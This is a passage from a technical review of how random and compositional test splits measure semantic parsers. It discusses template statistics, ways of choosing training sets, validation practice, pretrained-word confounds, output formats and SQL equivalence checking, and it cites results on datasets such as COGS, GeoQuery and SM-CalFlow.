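In some datasets u is much larger than 2%. Jiang and Usbeck (2022) examined the original test sets of several datasets of questions about large databases of facts in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*. They call a question compositional if its relations, classes and functions all occur in training, but never as that exact set. Such questions make up 15.7% of the test set in LC-QuAD 2.0 and 55.9% in the older LC-QuAD. With u at 55.9%, the first parser above would score about 54%. That loss would be obvious, but the score alone would not show whether new combinations, unclear wording or scoring faults had caused it.

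### How often a structure is missing from training

If a structure occurs in a share p of all examples, the chance that none of n randomly drawn training examples contains it is:

```
(1 − p)^n
```

Gupta and colleagues used 4,419 examples from Overnight. Four fifths of these would make a training set of 3,535 examples. A structure that occurs in one example in a thousand would have a 2.9% chance (0.999^3535) of being missing from a training set of that size.

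A structure missing from training lowers the score only if it appears in the test set, where it again accounts for a share p of the examples. Its expected contribution to u is p × (1 − p)^n, here about three test examples in 100,000. A common structure is almost certain to be in training, and a very rare one hardly ever appears in the test set, so u can be large only if there are many rare structures.

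This calculation counts a structure as familiar after one training example, but a parser may need more. The structure above has a 13% chance of occurring at most once in training and a 31% chance of occurring at most twice.

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how much repeated evidence matters. They trained small language models on an artificial task in which one random function combines two symbols and a second function combines the result with a third symbol. Each step in the test examples had occurred in training, but the combination had not. A model can solve such an example by substituting one pair of symbols for another if both pairs gave the same answer with the same third symbol in training.

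With 5,000 training examples, every test example had at least one such piece of evidence. But even with 10,000, the model learned the examples with little evidence much later than those with a lot. Chang and colleagues suggest that rare combinations in ordinary datasets pose the same problem. They come from the same pool as the training data, but a model has seen too few examples of them to handle them reliably.

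### New templates made of familiar pairs

Gupta and colleagues counted the templates, parent-child pairs and pairs of neighbouring siblings in five datasets. Their counts put an upper limit on u.

Suppose a random split sends 20% of the examples to the test set. A template is new there only if all of its examples go to the test set. For a template with c examples, this happens with a probability of about 0.2^c, and it then adds c examples with a new template. The average contribution is c × 0.2^c, which is 0.2 for a template with one example, 0.08 for two and 0.024 for three. No template contributes more than 0.2 on average. With K templates and N examples in the dataset:

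```
u  ≤  (0.2 × K) / (0.2 × N)  =  K / N
```

The same limit applies to pairs. The table includes SM-CalFlow, a dataset of dialogues about calendar events and office staff.

| Dataset | Examples | Templates | Pairs | Test examples with a new template (%) | Test examples with a new pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema2QA | 1,577,860 | 139 | 223 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| Overnight | 4,419 | 87 | 354 | at most 2.0 | at most 8.0 |
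| COVR | 100,000 | 29,141 | 298 | at most 29.1 | at most 0.3 |
| SM-CalFlow | 106,072 | 21,082 | 43,689 | at most 19.9 | at most 41.2 |
| ATIS | 5,037 | 1,149 | 5,091 | at most 22.8 | no limit |

A dataset would reach these limits only if nearly all of its structures occurred just once. Overnight has about 51 examples per template, so the true share of new templates is probably far below 2%. Nearly all the templates in a random Overnight test set also appear in training.

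COVR averages only 3.4 examples per template. Even if the examples were spread as evenly as possible across templates, about 480 of 20,000 random test examples would have a new template. The real number is probably much higher, because COVR's grammar generates short programs far more often than long ones, which leaves many long templates with a single example. New pairs, however, would appear in at most 60 of those 20,000 examples on average.

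A new template does not by itself make a program hard. The easiness rule rates a program as easy if all its pairs are familiar, and the pre-trained models averaged 94.6% on COVR's random template splits. A random test set from COVR therefore contains many new programs, but very few of the kind that cause failures.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar divide on a different task, applying chains of functions to strings. Networks that gave the answer directly scored between 70% and 100% on some kinds of new chain and close to zero on others, even with chains of only two functions. They did well when a new chain had the same effect as a familiar one, for instance because an extra function left most strings unchanged.

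The limits are much looser for ATIS and SM-CalFlow. The counted pairs include specific values, such as `find` above `dog`, so many of the pairs in ATIS probably contain the name of a city or an airline. In SM-CalFlow, over a third of the templates have only one example. These examples alone would make up more than 6% of a random test set, and none of their templates would appear in the training set. A random split of datasets like these tests some new structures, but mixes them with many familiar ones.

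### A test set sampled for variety

A test set can cover many more structures without holding any of them out of training on purpose. Gupta and colleagues built such test sets from subtrees, by which they mean connected pieces of a program tree with up to four symbols. A single symbol also counts. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the most frequent subtree that has not had a turn yet.
2. Among the examples that contain it, choose one whose template is not yet in the sample, with preference for the most common such template.
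3. Move this example to the test set and return to step 1. Once every subtree has had a turn, start again with the full list.

In a pool of 100 requests, 98 might have the same template as "number of black dogs", while the other two are "there are black dogs" and "number of round black dogs". A random test set of three would contain both of those two requests about once in 1,650 draws. The algorithm picks one example of each template because it starts with subtrees that all 100 programs share, such as `find` above `dog`, and takes a new template each time.

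Gupta and colleagues compare this to testing a classifier on equal numbers of each class, even if some classes are rare in training. The resulting score reflects how many kinds of program a parser can handle, while the score on a random split reflects the share of typical requests it gets right.

When they trained BART-Base on random samples of the remaining examples, it did much worse on these varied test sets than on random ones. They published the results as curves, without exact figures. They then chose the training examples by subtree as well, taking a random example in step 2. As these training sets grew, accuracy on the varied test sets soon caught up with accuracy on random ones for every dataset except ATIS. So on the other datasets, most of the extra difficulty came from structures that a random training sample had missed.

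They do not explain the exception. One likely reason is that ATIS has 41,536 different subtrees in 5,037 examples, about eight per example, so even a carefully chosen training set would leave many of them out.

Varied training sets also helped on the usual test sets. They beat randomly sampled training sets in nine of ten combinations of dataset and split, and in several cases reached the same accuracy with about half as many examples. The exception was the random split of SM-CalFlow, where so many structures occur only once.

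### Choosing training examples by local structure

Bogin and colleagues had already tried a simpler method, based on their finding that missing local structures cause failures. They started with an empty training set. At each step, they picked a random local structure that the set still lacked and added a random example containing it. Once the set contained every local structure, they picked from all of them.

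On template splits of COVR, ATIS and Schema2QA, the method matched or beat random sampling in almost every case. The experiments used five splits per dataset and three samples for each split and training-set size. The method never uses the test programs, so it cannot simply pick the structures that the test requires.

However, Gupta and colleagues found that training sets chosen by pairs, as in Bogin and colleagues' method, often led to lower accuracy on a random split than randomly chosen sets did. Choosing the most frequent missing pair first, instead of a random one, largely fixed this and reduced accuracy on the template splits only slightly.

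When u is small, the score on a random test set depends almost entirely on common structures. In a training set of fixed size, each example of a rare structure leaves room for one fewer example of a common one. Someone who judged training sets only by this score could therefore reject one that improves accuracy on new structures.

### Correlations shared by training and test

A sample can mislead a parser even when a structure is rare rather than missing. If `filter` rarely occurs in training programs that contain `exists`, the parser may learn to avoid `filter` after `exists`, although the grammar allows the two together. This correlation is spurious because it comes from the sample, not the language. A large random test set from the same pool will have much the same correlation, so the parser seldom loses points for relying on it.

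Gupta and colleagues measured such correlations with mutual information. For two subtrees A and B, each program falls into one of four cases, depending on whether it contains both, only A, only B or neither. The measure compares how often each case occurs with how often it would occur if the subtrees were independent:

```
MI(A, B) = sum over the four cases of
           p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]
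```

Here a and b record whether a program contains A and B, and the logarithm is base 2. In the following examples, 50 of 100 programs contain `exists` and 50 contain `filter`.

| Both | Only `exists` | Only `filter` | Neither | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, one symbol gives no information about the other. In the last row, a program contains `exists` exactly when it lacks `filter`.

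The researchers averaged this value over all pairs of subtrees in a sample. Samples chosen by subtree had a lower average than random samples. For training sets of 100 and 300 examples from COVR, Overnight and Schema2QA, accuracy tended to be higher when the average was lower. The rank correlations between the average and accuracy ranged from −0.39 to −0.83 on random splits and from −0.56 to −0.68 on template splits.

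These results do not prove that weaker correlations caused the improvement. The varied samples also contained more distinct subtrees, which could have raised accuracy by itself. Rare subtrees also automatically lower the average mutual information. The mutual information of two subtrees cannot exceed the entropy of either one, and a subtree that appears in one of 100 programs has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A sample with many rare subtrees will therefore have a low average even if its common subtrees remain strongly correlated.

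### Choosing a model on random validation data

Random data can hide failures even before the final test. While training a network, researchers regularly check it on a validation set, or development set, to choose settings and often to decide when to stop. If this set is a random sample, nearly every version of the network may score perfectly on it.

The original experiments on COGS used early stopping, which ends training once the validation result has failed to improve for several checks in a row. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that this had made Transformers look much worse at generalisation than they are. With early stopping, the Transformer scored 35% on the generalisation test. When they turned it off in the original code and changed nothing else, the score rose to 65%. With other settings, including a fixed learning rate and a different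 scaling of the word representations, it reached 81%.

The network learned to handle familiar structures long before it stopped improving on new ones. In some runs, early stopping would have left it with less than half of its final generalisation accuracy.

The table compares several versions of the Transformer on COGS and on a SCAN test that requires longer outputs than any in training. The versions differ in how they represent each word's position and how they combine that representation with the word itself.

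| Test | Version | Random validation (%) | Generalisation test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Word representations scaled up | 100 | 78 |
| COGS | No scaling | 100 | 62 |
| COGS | Position representations scaled down | 100 | 80 |
| SCAN | Position counted from the start | 100 | 30 |
| SCAN | Distance between words | 100 | 72 |
| SCAN | Distance between words, same weights in every layer | 100 | 100 |

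A researcher who saw only the third column would have no reason to prefer any of these versions. Better settings barely helped on the MCD splits of CFQ, where all the versions that Csordás and colleagues tried averaged about 20%, compared with 19% in the original experiments.

They recommend a separate validation set for generalisation, perhaps with an even harder test set, so that tuning on the validation set does not also tune the model to the test set. They also advise choosing models by accuracy rather than by loss, the error measure that training minimises. On COGS and on one of CFQ's splits, loss and accuracy on the new structures rose together. The network got more examples right, but its loss on those it still got wrong grew enough to raise the overall loss. Choosing the version with the lowest loss would therefore have given poor accuracy.

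Bogin and colleagues used the test set, rather than random validation data, to decide when to stop training. They considered this acceptable because they wanted to learn which examples are hard, not to build a better parser. Gupta and colleagues did the same when comparing training sets. This slightly inflates the scores, but that matters less for such comparisons because every model and training set had the same advantage.

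### When a random test set gives the right answer

Random splits are useful for estimating a parser's accuracy in use when users send the same mixture of requests as the dataset contains. The parser with 98% accuracy on familiar structures and 20% on new ones would then get about 96.4% of requests right. Its failures on new structures would be rare in use, as they are in the test set. A compositional split would give a much lower score and understate how useful the parser is.

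Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested this on morphological segmentation, the task of dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s". For each of 19 languages, they set aside part of the data as a new sample. They divided the rest into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially, which means that they made the word parts in the two sets as different as possible. They then checked how well the evaluation score predicted the score on the new sample. These are the results for their best model, as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

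| New sample | Split of the remaining data | Evaluation score | Score on the new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial | Random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.59 |

When the new sample was random, the random split predicted the score exactly, and the adversarial split underestimated it. The exact match is unsurprising because the evaluation set and the new sample were both random draws from the same data. When the new sample was deliberately different, the random split overestimated the score by 0.15. It still produced a better model than the adversarial split and predicted the order of the four models tested slightly more reliably.

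Real use may not look like a random draw from the original data. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, collected new samples for seven language tasks from sources similar to the original ones, such as another news agency or a later year. Random splits gave overly optimistic scores on all seven. Adversarial splits came closer on average but were often too optimistic as well. A random split can also rank models wrongly. In one case, a part-of-speech tagger scored 0.962 with an extra layer and 0.952 without it, but on the new sample the version without the layer was slightly ahead, at 0.930 against 0.927.

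In *Beyond I.I.D.*, Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) doubt that anyone can collect a training set for a large database that matches what users will ask. The part of Freebase they used has 6,265 relations, which form nearly 20 million pairs, even if most make no sense together. Developers could keep adding users' questions to the training data, but in each round the parser would fail on the questions the data did not yet cover.

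Herzig and Berant's GeoQuery results show how much a change in u can matter. Their generated training data lacked the templates of 23.5% of the real questions. With their parser's accuracy on covered and missing templates, the formula for the score gives:

```
0.765 × 78.7%  +  0.235 × 10.7%  =  62.7%
```

This is close to the 61.9% they measured on real questions. A random test set drawn from the grammar's output would have contained few new templates, so the score on it would have shown little of this loss.

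Reporting a separate score for each kind of question avoids the problem. Gu and colleagues did this for GrailQA, a dataset of 64,331 questions about Freebase. Its test set has ordinary questions, questions that combine known relations in new programs, and questions with relations or other items absent from training. *FC-KBQA* (2023) lists exact-match scores for a parser called ReTrack: 58.1% overall, 84.4% on ordinary questions, 61.5% on new combinations and 44.6% on questions with unseen items. A reader who expects half of users' questions to be ordinary and half to be new combinations can estimate from these scores that ReTrack would get about 73% right.

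## Whether an easily worded dataset isolates composition

A separate score for new combinations shows how often a parser fails on them, but not why. Those questions may also be worded in harder ways or scored less fairly. Many researchers therefore choose datasets whose wording gives parsers little trouble. Bogin and colleagues reason that if models score highly on a random split, their errors on a compositional split must come from composition, not from ambiguity or from matching words to symbols.

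### An argument by subtraction

A high random-split score shows that the model has learned the words and the output language, and that the scoring accepts most of its correct programs. Suppose a model scores 95% on a random split and 60% on a template split. Unclear wording, scoring faults and all other problems together cause the 5% error rate on the random test set. If they cause no more errors than that on the template test set, new combinations account for at least 35 points of its 40% error rate.

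That assumption holds only under certain conditions:

- The model, its settings and the rule for ending training are the same for both splits.
- The training sets are about equally large and varied.
- Every symbol in the test programs occurs in training, often enough for the model to learn it.
- The scoring rejects correct programs equally often on both test sets.
- The sentences are equally clear in both test sets.
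- The training data give the model enough evidence to work out what the new combinations mean.

The subtraction also requires the random-split score. Bogin and colleagues write that it is high for their datasets but do not report it for any of them. They mention one exception, a model that encoded the sentences with a recurrent network and scored too low even on a random split, so they used BERT as the encoder instead. The closest published score for Overnight's human wording is only 61.6%, so the low scores on new templates cannot measure composition alone.

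A dataset can also be easy for one model and hard for another. Sun and colleagues found that Neural-BTG scored only 68.8% on COGS's random test set, where the other five models all scored above 99%. Neural-BTG had not fully learned the task, so its 2.8% on COGS's generalisation set is partly due to something other than a failure of composition.

### A parser for new combinations and varied wording

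Shaw and colleagues object to studying composition only with clean wording, because a useful parser has to handle new combinations and human wording at once. Most earlier work tested either new combinations in generated sentences or human wording on a random split. Shaw and colleagues also found that success on generated sentences was a poor predictor of success on human ones. CGPS outscored T5-Base on the length split of SCAN, whose sentences are generated, by 20.3% to 14.4%, but scored 9.3% to T5-Base's 39.1% on the length split of GeoQuery, whose questions people wrote.

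Their own parser, NQG-T5, combines a grammar with T5. The grammar comes from the training data, through a search that looks for a small set of rules. The search starts with one rule per training example, which pairs the whole sentence with the whole program. It then adds more general rules that make old ones unnecessary, as long as the grammar can still generate every training pair and the following cost goes down:

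```
cost = a × (number of blanks in the rules)
     + b × (number of words and program symbols in the rules)
     − sum over training pairs of
       log₂ (derivations of the pair / derivations of the sentence)
```

The constants a and b set the price of a blank and of a word. The last term raises the cost if the grammar can also derive other programs for a training sentence. For example, the search might start with these four rules for SCAN, with shortened action names:

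```
X → ⟨ walk ,  WALK ⟩
X → ⟨ run ,  RUN ⟩
X → ⟨ walk thrice ,  WALK WALK WALK ⟩
X → ⟨ run thrice ,  RUN RUN RUN ⟩
```

The last two rules contain ten words and symbols. The single rule X → ⟨ X₁ thrice , X₁ X₁ X₁ ⟩, which has one word and four blanks, can replace both. If a and b are both 1, this lowers the objective by five. With a rule for "jump", the grammar can also parse "jump thrice".

A BERT-based network scores the possible derivations of a new sentence and picks the best one. If the grammar cannot derive the sentence, the parser returns T5's answer.

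| Test | Sentences the grammar covers (%) | Grammar's answers that are correct (%) | T5-Base alone (%) | Hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 100 |
| SCAN, MCD | 100 | 100 | 15.4 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard | 80.2 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| GeoQuery, template | 64.5 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.3 | 86.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 43.7 | 94.1 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
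| Spider, TMCD | 0.6 | 85.7 | 60.9 | 60.8 |

The hybrid solves SCAN completely but gets over 40% of the questions in GeoQuery's TMCD split wrong. On that split, the grammar covers 43.7% of the questions and gets 94.1% of those right, which contributes about 41 points of accuracy, so T5 must supply the other 15.5. T5 alone must have correctly answered about 89% of the questions that the grammar covers and only 28% of the rest, so the grammar mostly answered questions that T5 could already handle. The grammar helped much more on the length split, where the same calculation gives T5 only 56% on the covered questions, compared with the grammar's 86.4%.

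The grammar covers less of GeoQuery because its rules must match the words of a question exactly. One rule pairs "X₁ have X₂ running through them" with `intersection(X₁, traverse_1(X₂))`. A question that expresses the same relation with "crossed by" needs another rule. On Spider, the search found almost no useful rules because SQL often splits the meaning of one phrase across several parts of a query.

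### Do different tests agree?

If two datasets measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider often did not. Their six models form 15 pairs, and the measure of agreement, Kendall's rank correlation, depends on how many of these pairs both splits put in the same order:

```
agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 15
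```

The average of 0.22 means that two splits agree on about nine pairs and disagree on six. The researchers set the threshold for high agreement at 0.7, just below the average for repeated runs on the same split, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached it.

Five of those ten compare a random or standard split with a compositional one. For instance, the models rank in much the same order on GeoQuery's standard split as on Spider's template split (0.84). The ranking on Spider's template split may therefore depend more on how well the models parse human questions in general than on how well they combine parts.

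Model rankings agreed far more between splits of human-written datasets (0.54) than between splits of generated datasets (0.22), and they agreed least between a human-written and a generated dataset (0.19). A ranking from clean, generated sentences is therefore weak evidence of how the same models will rank on human-written questions, even if each dataset fairly tests some kind of composition.

These averages are rough. With six models, the agreement shifts by 0.13 if a single pair of models changes places. The only human-written datasets are GeoQuery and Spider, and in 12 of their 28 pairs of splits, both splits come from the same dataset. SCAN supplies eight of the ten generated splits. On its "jump" test, five of the six models scored between 0.0% and 0.4%, so the order within ten of the 15 pairs of models is almost arbitrary. Sun and colleagues found no relation between average scores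 and agreement across all splits, so near-zero scores probably do not explain the whole result.

### Words learned before the experiment

In COGS, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject. This control fails for a model pre-trained on web text, which almost certainly contains sentences with "hedgehog" as the object. Psychologists avoid this problem by testing children on invented words such as "wug", since a child may remember the plural of a real word.

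Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, reported roughly 83% accuracy on the COGS generalisation set with real words. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, tested T5-Base after replacing COGS's controlled words with strings such as "bahufowu", which they had checked did not occur in T5's pre-training text. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 69%.

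They also gave each controlled word a new embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. Accuracy then fell to between 6% and 32%, depending on the starting values.

The random test set contains none of the controlled words, so accuracy on it stayed at 99.8% or higher throughout. Someone who relied on the subtraction would attribute the whole drop to composition in every case. To check this, Kim and colleagues added a test set with new sentences that use the controlled words in the same way as in training:

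| Controlled words | Random test (%) | Familiar use (%) | New use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 99.8 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Strings like "bahufowu" | 99.8 | 69.9 | 74.0 |
| Strings like "dvalcxw" | 99.8 | 75.0 | 79.8 |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 99.8 | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| New embeddings, average of existing ones | 99.9 | 37.9 | 7.0 |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse on new uses than on familiar ones. Its lower scores therefore seem to come from the difficulty of learning a strange word from one example, not from combining it with other words. With new embeddings, T5 did much worse on new uses than on familiar ones, which does point to composition. Kim and colleagues count both kinds of loss as evidence that earlier work overestimated compositional generalisation, but their control supports this much better for the embeddings than for the strings.

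The number of examples matters for models without pre-training too. *COGS* (2020), which introduced the dataset, reports that all three of its models handled new uses of words significantly better with 100 training examples per controlled word than with one.

Pre-training also seems to help in ways other than exposing the model to the test words. Orhan found that pre-training only on languages other than English, or only on program code, significantly improved generalisation on both SCAN and COGS, even though such text should contain few English sentences that use those words.

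Sun and colleagues extended the experiment to GeoQuery's standard and TMCD splits and to SCAN's "turn left" test. With invented words, the pre-trained models' scores again dropped sharply, but the other models' scores did not. The extended experiment included no test of familiar uses like the one for COGS, so the drop could come from the words, composition or both.

### When the output format lowers the score

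A program's format includes choices that have nothing to do with meaning. In COGS's format, the logical form for "Noah chased a dog" is:

```
chase.agent(x_1, Noah) AND chase.theme(x_1, x_3) AND dog(x_3)
```

Each variable is numbered by its word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so `x_1` is the chasing and `x_3` is the dog. Other numbers would express the same meaning if each variable kept its own number throughout, but only these count as correct under exact match.

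Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, changed such details and retrained small networks without pre-training. They first removed the `x` and the underscore, which the network writes as separate symbols. This raised a Transformer's score from 74.4% to 91.9% on a test where names seen only as subjects in training appear as objects. Before the change, the network probably tended to write `x` where a name belonged, because a comma comes before `x` 44,846 times in the training data but before Emma, the most common name, only 4,279 times.

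The numbering also makes deeply nested sentences harder. They are longer than any training sentence, so their logical forms contain position numbers that never appear in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones, which introduced the high numbers but no deeper nesting. With enough of these examples, the networks scored far above the best published results on nested sentences.

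The numbering had a similar effect on sentences such as "The cake on the table burned", where the modifier belongs to the subject. In training, modifiers occur only in objects and so always have fairly high numbers. Moving the object to the front in some training sentences raised the Transformer's score from 0% to 18.6%. Adding phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" raised it to as much as 82.7%. But some of these phrases were subjects, so the training data then contained something close to the held-out structure, which makes the smaller gain better evidence about the numbering.

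Wu and colleagues put several of these changes into a new dataset, ReCOGS, and numbered its variables randomly. They scored outputs by semantic exact match, which ignores the order of conditions and accepts any consistent renaming of variables. Under this metric, `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` matches `table(1) AND sturdy(1)` but not `table(46) AND sturdy(7)`, where the table and the sturdy thing may be different objects.

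ReCOGS is still hard. Both networks scored nearly 100% on the random test, but on sentences with modified subjects the LSTM scored only 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Overall scores rose when Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers, so the old numbering had also given the networks a useful clue. A high random-split score therefore does not show whether the format distorts results on new combinations, or whether it makes them look harder or easier than they are.

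A simpler format can also lose part of the meaning. Wu and colleagues criticise a version of COGS without variables, in which the program for "A zebra needs to walk" is `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`. The program could also mean that one zebra needs another zebra to walk. Models score highly on this version partly because they don't have to solve the hard problem of tracking whether both mentions refer to the same zebra.

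### What the training data leave open

Training data that contain modifiers only in objects support two conclusions, that modifiers can appear anywhere or that they can appear only in objects. Real languages do restrict where some modifiers can appear. In English, for example, "the cat is asleep" is correct but "the asleep cat" is not. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that a test is unfair if the training data do not settle which conclusion is right.

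Adding sentences with modified subjects to ReCOGS's training data raised a Transformer's score on the modified-subject test from 4% to 87%. The added sentences used only the preposition "beside", so "in" and "on" still appeared only in objects during training. The model could combine the parts once its training data contained evidence that subjects can be modified.

Bogin and colleagues created splits that held out a local structure and all similar structures. On COVR, the models did far better when half of the similar structures stayed in training. Those structures may have provided evidence that was missing from the harder splits, so a low score on the harder splits does not necessarily show that the models cannot compose.

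People may not need to see modified subjects in a new language before they can produce them. Jabbar and colleagues discuss an experiment where adults learned an invented language from sentences with modified objects only, then produced modified subjects significantly more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues reply that these adults already knew a language, so a pre-trained model is the fairer comparison. Such a model can have read many English sentences with modified subjects, provided it has not been trained to translate them into programs.

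Kim and colleagues had already rejected this view. They want to test whether a model can work out a new sentence from related ones without having seen similar sentences elsewhere, and pre-training makes that impossible. They acknowledge that their invented words do not solve the problem for new sentence structures, since researchers would have to remove every sentence with those structures from the pre-training text.

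T5-Base scored 76% on ReCOGS sentences with modified subjects. Jabbar and colleagues attribute this score to the model's knowledge of English. But T5-Base had scored 0% on the same kind of sentence in the original COGS, so pre-training was not enough without ReCOGS's new format and additional training examples.

### Comparing programs by meaning

Fair scoring is hard even without a compositional split. Sun and colleagues had to correct spaces and missing symbols in the models' outputs before scoring them by exact match, because some models cannot reproduce the reference programs character for character.

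For SQL, the usual alternative is to compare the queries' results on a test database, but a wrong query can return the right result by chance. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a database on which the results differ. For example, a table with one row whose `id` is 2 distinguishes a query for all rows with `id > 1` from one with `id > 2`. The program turns both queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to look for such a database, with at most five rows in each table. If it finds none, the queries may still differ on a larger database.

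Under this check, the accuracy of ten recent parsers fell by 10 to 14 points on 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used collection of questions with SQL queries. The top-ranked parser fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and dropped to fourth place.

Many of the newly rejected queries were not wrong. A formal check can show that a query differs from the reference, but not which of the two answers the question. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 disagreements between the top parser and the reference queries. The parser was at fault in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%, while most of the others came from mistakes in the reference queries. On 36 questions, all ten parsers had passed the ordinary test but differed from the reference under the stricter check. The reference was faulty in 31 of these cases, and the parsers were clearly wrong in only two.

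BIRD's questions were not divided by template, so these results do not show how much scoring distorts the gap between random and compositional splits. Faults that are equally common in both test sets have little effect on the gap in points. But longer programs usually have more equivalent forms, so exact match may reject more correct answers on a compositional test set with longer programs.

### What clean sentences can establish

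Clean data are most useful when researchers change only the training set. When Jabbar and colleagues added subjects with "beside" to the training set, the test sentences, output format and scoring stayed the same, so none of these can explain the improvement. The same reasoning applies to Bogin and colleagues' splits with and without similar structures, except that those splits also differ in training set size and test examples. Such experiments can show which combinations missing from the training set cause a given model to fail in a given output language.

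A single drop in accuracy from a random to a compositional split shows only that the model did not generalise to those examples from that training set. Before attributing the drop to composition in general, researchers need to rule out rare words, unfamiliar variable numbers and training data that do not determine the right answer. A high score on the random split does not rule out any of these.

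Clean data also cannot show how much accuracy a parser will lose when people ask for something new, or which parser will lose least. People express new combinations in new phrases, such as "mother" for a female parent, and many generated datasets leave such phrases out. Answering these questions requires test sets worded by people, with both a random and a compositional split. To measure how much of the loss comes from wording, researchers also need generated sentences for the same programs, as in Overnight, and scores for both wordings on both splits.

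## What the splits measure in large pretrained models

A template or grammar split treats a combination as new if the training set lacks it. A network without pretraining has learned only from that training set. A large language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text and code, which may include the combinations the split treats as new. Many researchers also never train it on the dataset. They use in-context learning instead, putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the test question. A score on the same split therefore means something different for a large language model than for a network without pretraining.

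### What "unseen" means after pre-training

A combination may be missing from the prompt, from the pool of examples that supplies the prompt, or from the pre-training text, but a split controls only which examples are in the pool.

Even with an ordinary random split, a prompt can leave out much of what the test set covers. On GeoQuery's standard split, Codex got 53.7% of the questions right when Levy and colleagues prompted it with 24 random training examples. T5, fine-tuned on the whole training set, got 90.3%.

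People outside the developer usually don't know what a model's pre-training text leaves out. In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) distinguish productivity, the ability to understand complex expressions one has never encountered, from systematicity, the ability to understand other combinations of parts one knows. They test only systematicity, because developers often keep their pre-training data secret and published collections are too large to search for more than exact copies. This doesn't fully avoid the problem, since the pre-training text may also contain the particular combinations being tested.

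A large pretrained model may have been trained on the test set, a problem called contamination. ATIS and GeoQuery date from the 1990s, and papers about such datasets print questions together with their programs. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) judged in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* that their datasets' program formats were unlikely to occur in pre-training data, but they did not measure this.

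Low scores can at least be evidence against memorisation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Battle of the Large Language Models*, tested chat models of the time on Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' template splits. They gave GPT-3.5 a description of the database but no solved examples, and counted a query as correct if it returned the right answer. GPT-3.5 got 70.9% on Spider but only 1.4% on ATIS and 0.0% on Advising, so it had probably not memorised the queries in the last two datasets.

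A template split doesn't measure composition when the model gets no examples in the prompt and no training on the dataset, because nothing has been held out. On GeoQuery, adding a single random example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score from 15.4% to 42.3%. One example can't demonstrate many structures, so it probably helped by showing the model how the dataset's queries are written.

### Model size and three ways of using a model

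Qiu and colleagues asked whether larger models handle new combinations better. They compared T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and PaLM models with 8 to 540 billion, using three methods. Fine-tuning changes all the parameters, prompt tuning trains only a small set of added parameters that act as a prompt, and in-context learning trains none.

One of their datasets, SM-CalFlow-CS, consists of requests about calendar events and about who works for whom. The compositional test requests involve both, as in "create an event with my manager", and the training set contains only 8, 16 or 32 such requests. The table gives some of the exact-match scores that Levy and colleagues list, in percent. The last column is for the training set with 32 requests that involve both.

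| Model and method | GeoQuery, standard | GeoQuery, template | GeoQuery, TMCD | GeoQuery, length | SM-CalFlow-CS, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 84.8 | 69.2 | 40.0 | 58.9 |
| PaLM 62B, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 85.1 | 72.7 | 44.2 | 51.1 |
| T5-11B, prompt tuning | 93.6 | 87.7 | 81.2 | 41.5 | 23.6 |
| PaLM 540B, in-context | 86.8 | 76.6 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 11.7 |

With fine-tuning, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones on compositional splits, and sometimes did worse, except on CFQ. PaLM 62B has about 280 times as many parameters as T5-Base, but it scored at most about 4 points higher on GeoQuery and almost 8 points lower on SM-CalFlow-CS. In-context learning improved steadily with model size, but the largest PaLM still mostly scored below much smaller fine-tuned models. Prompt tuning benefited more from size than fine-tuning did.

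Fine-tuning may have gained so little partly because the model tended to produce symbol sequences that were common in training. For "what river flows through m0", where `m0` stands for a name, T5-11B produced `loc_2`, which means "located in", instead of `traverse_2`. In the training programs, `loc_2` followed `river` 51 times and `traverse_2` only 4 times. In 72% of the model's errors on this TMCD split, the wrong three-symbol sequence was more common in training than the right one.

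Larger fine-tuned models were also more likely to stay within one of the two domains in SM-CalFlow-CS. When asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the team's members, while T5-11B created an event titled "Team Meeting".

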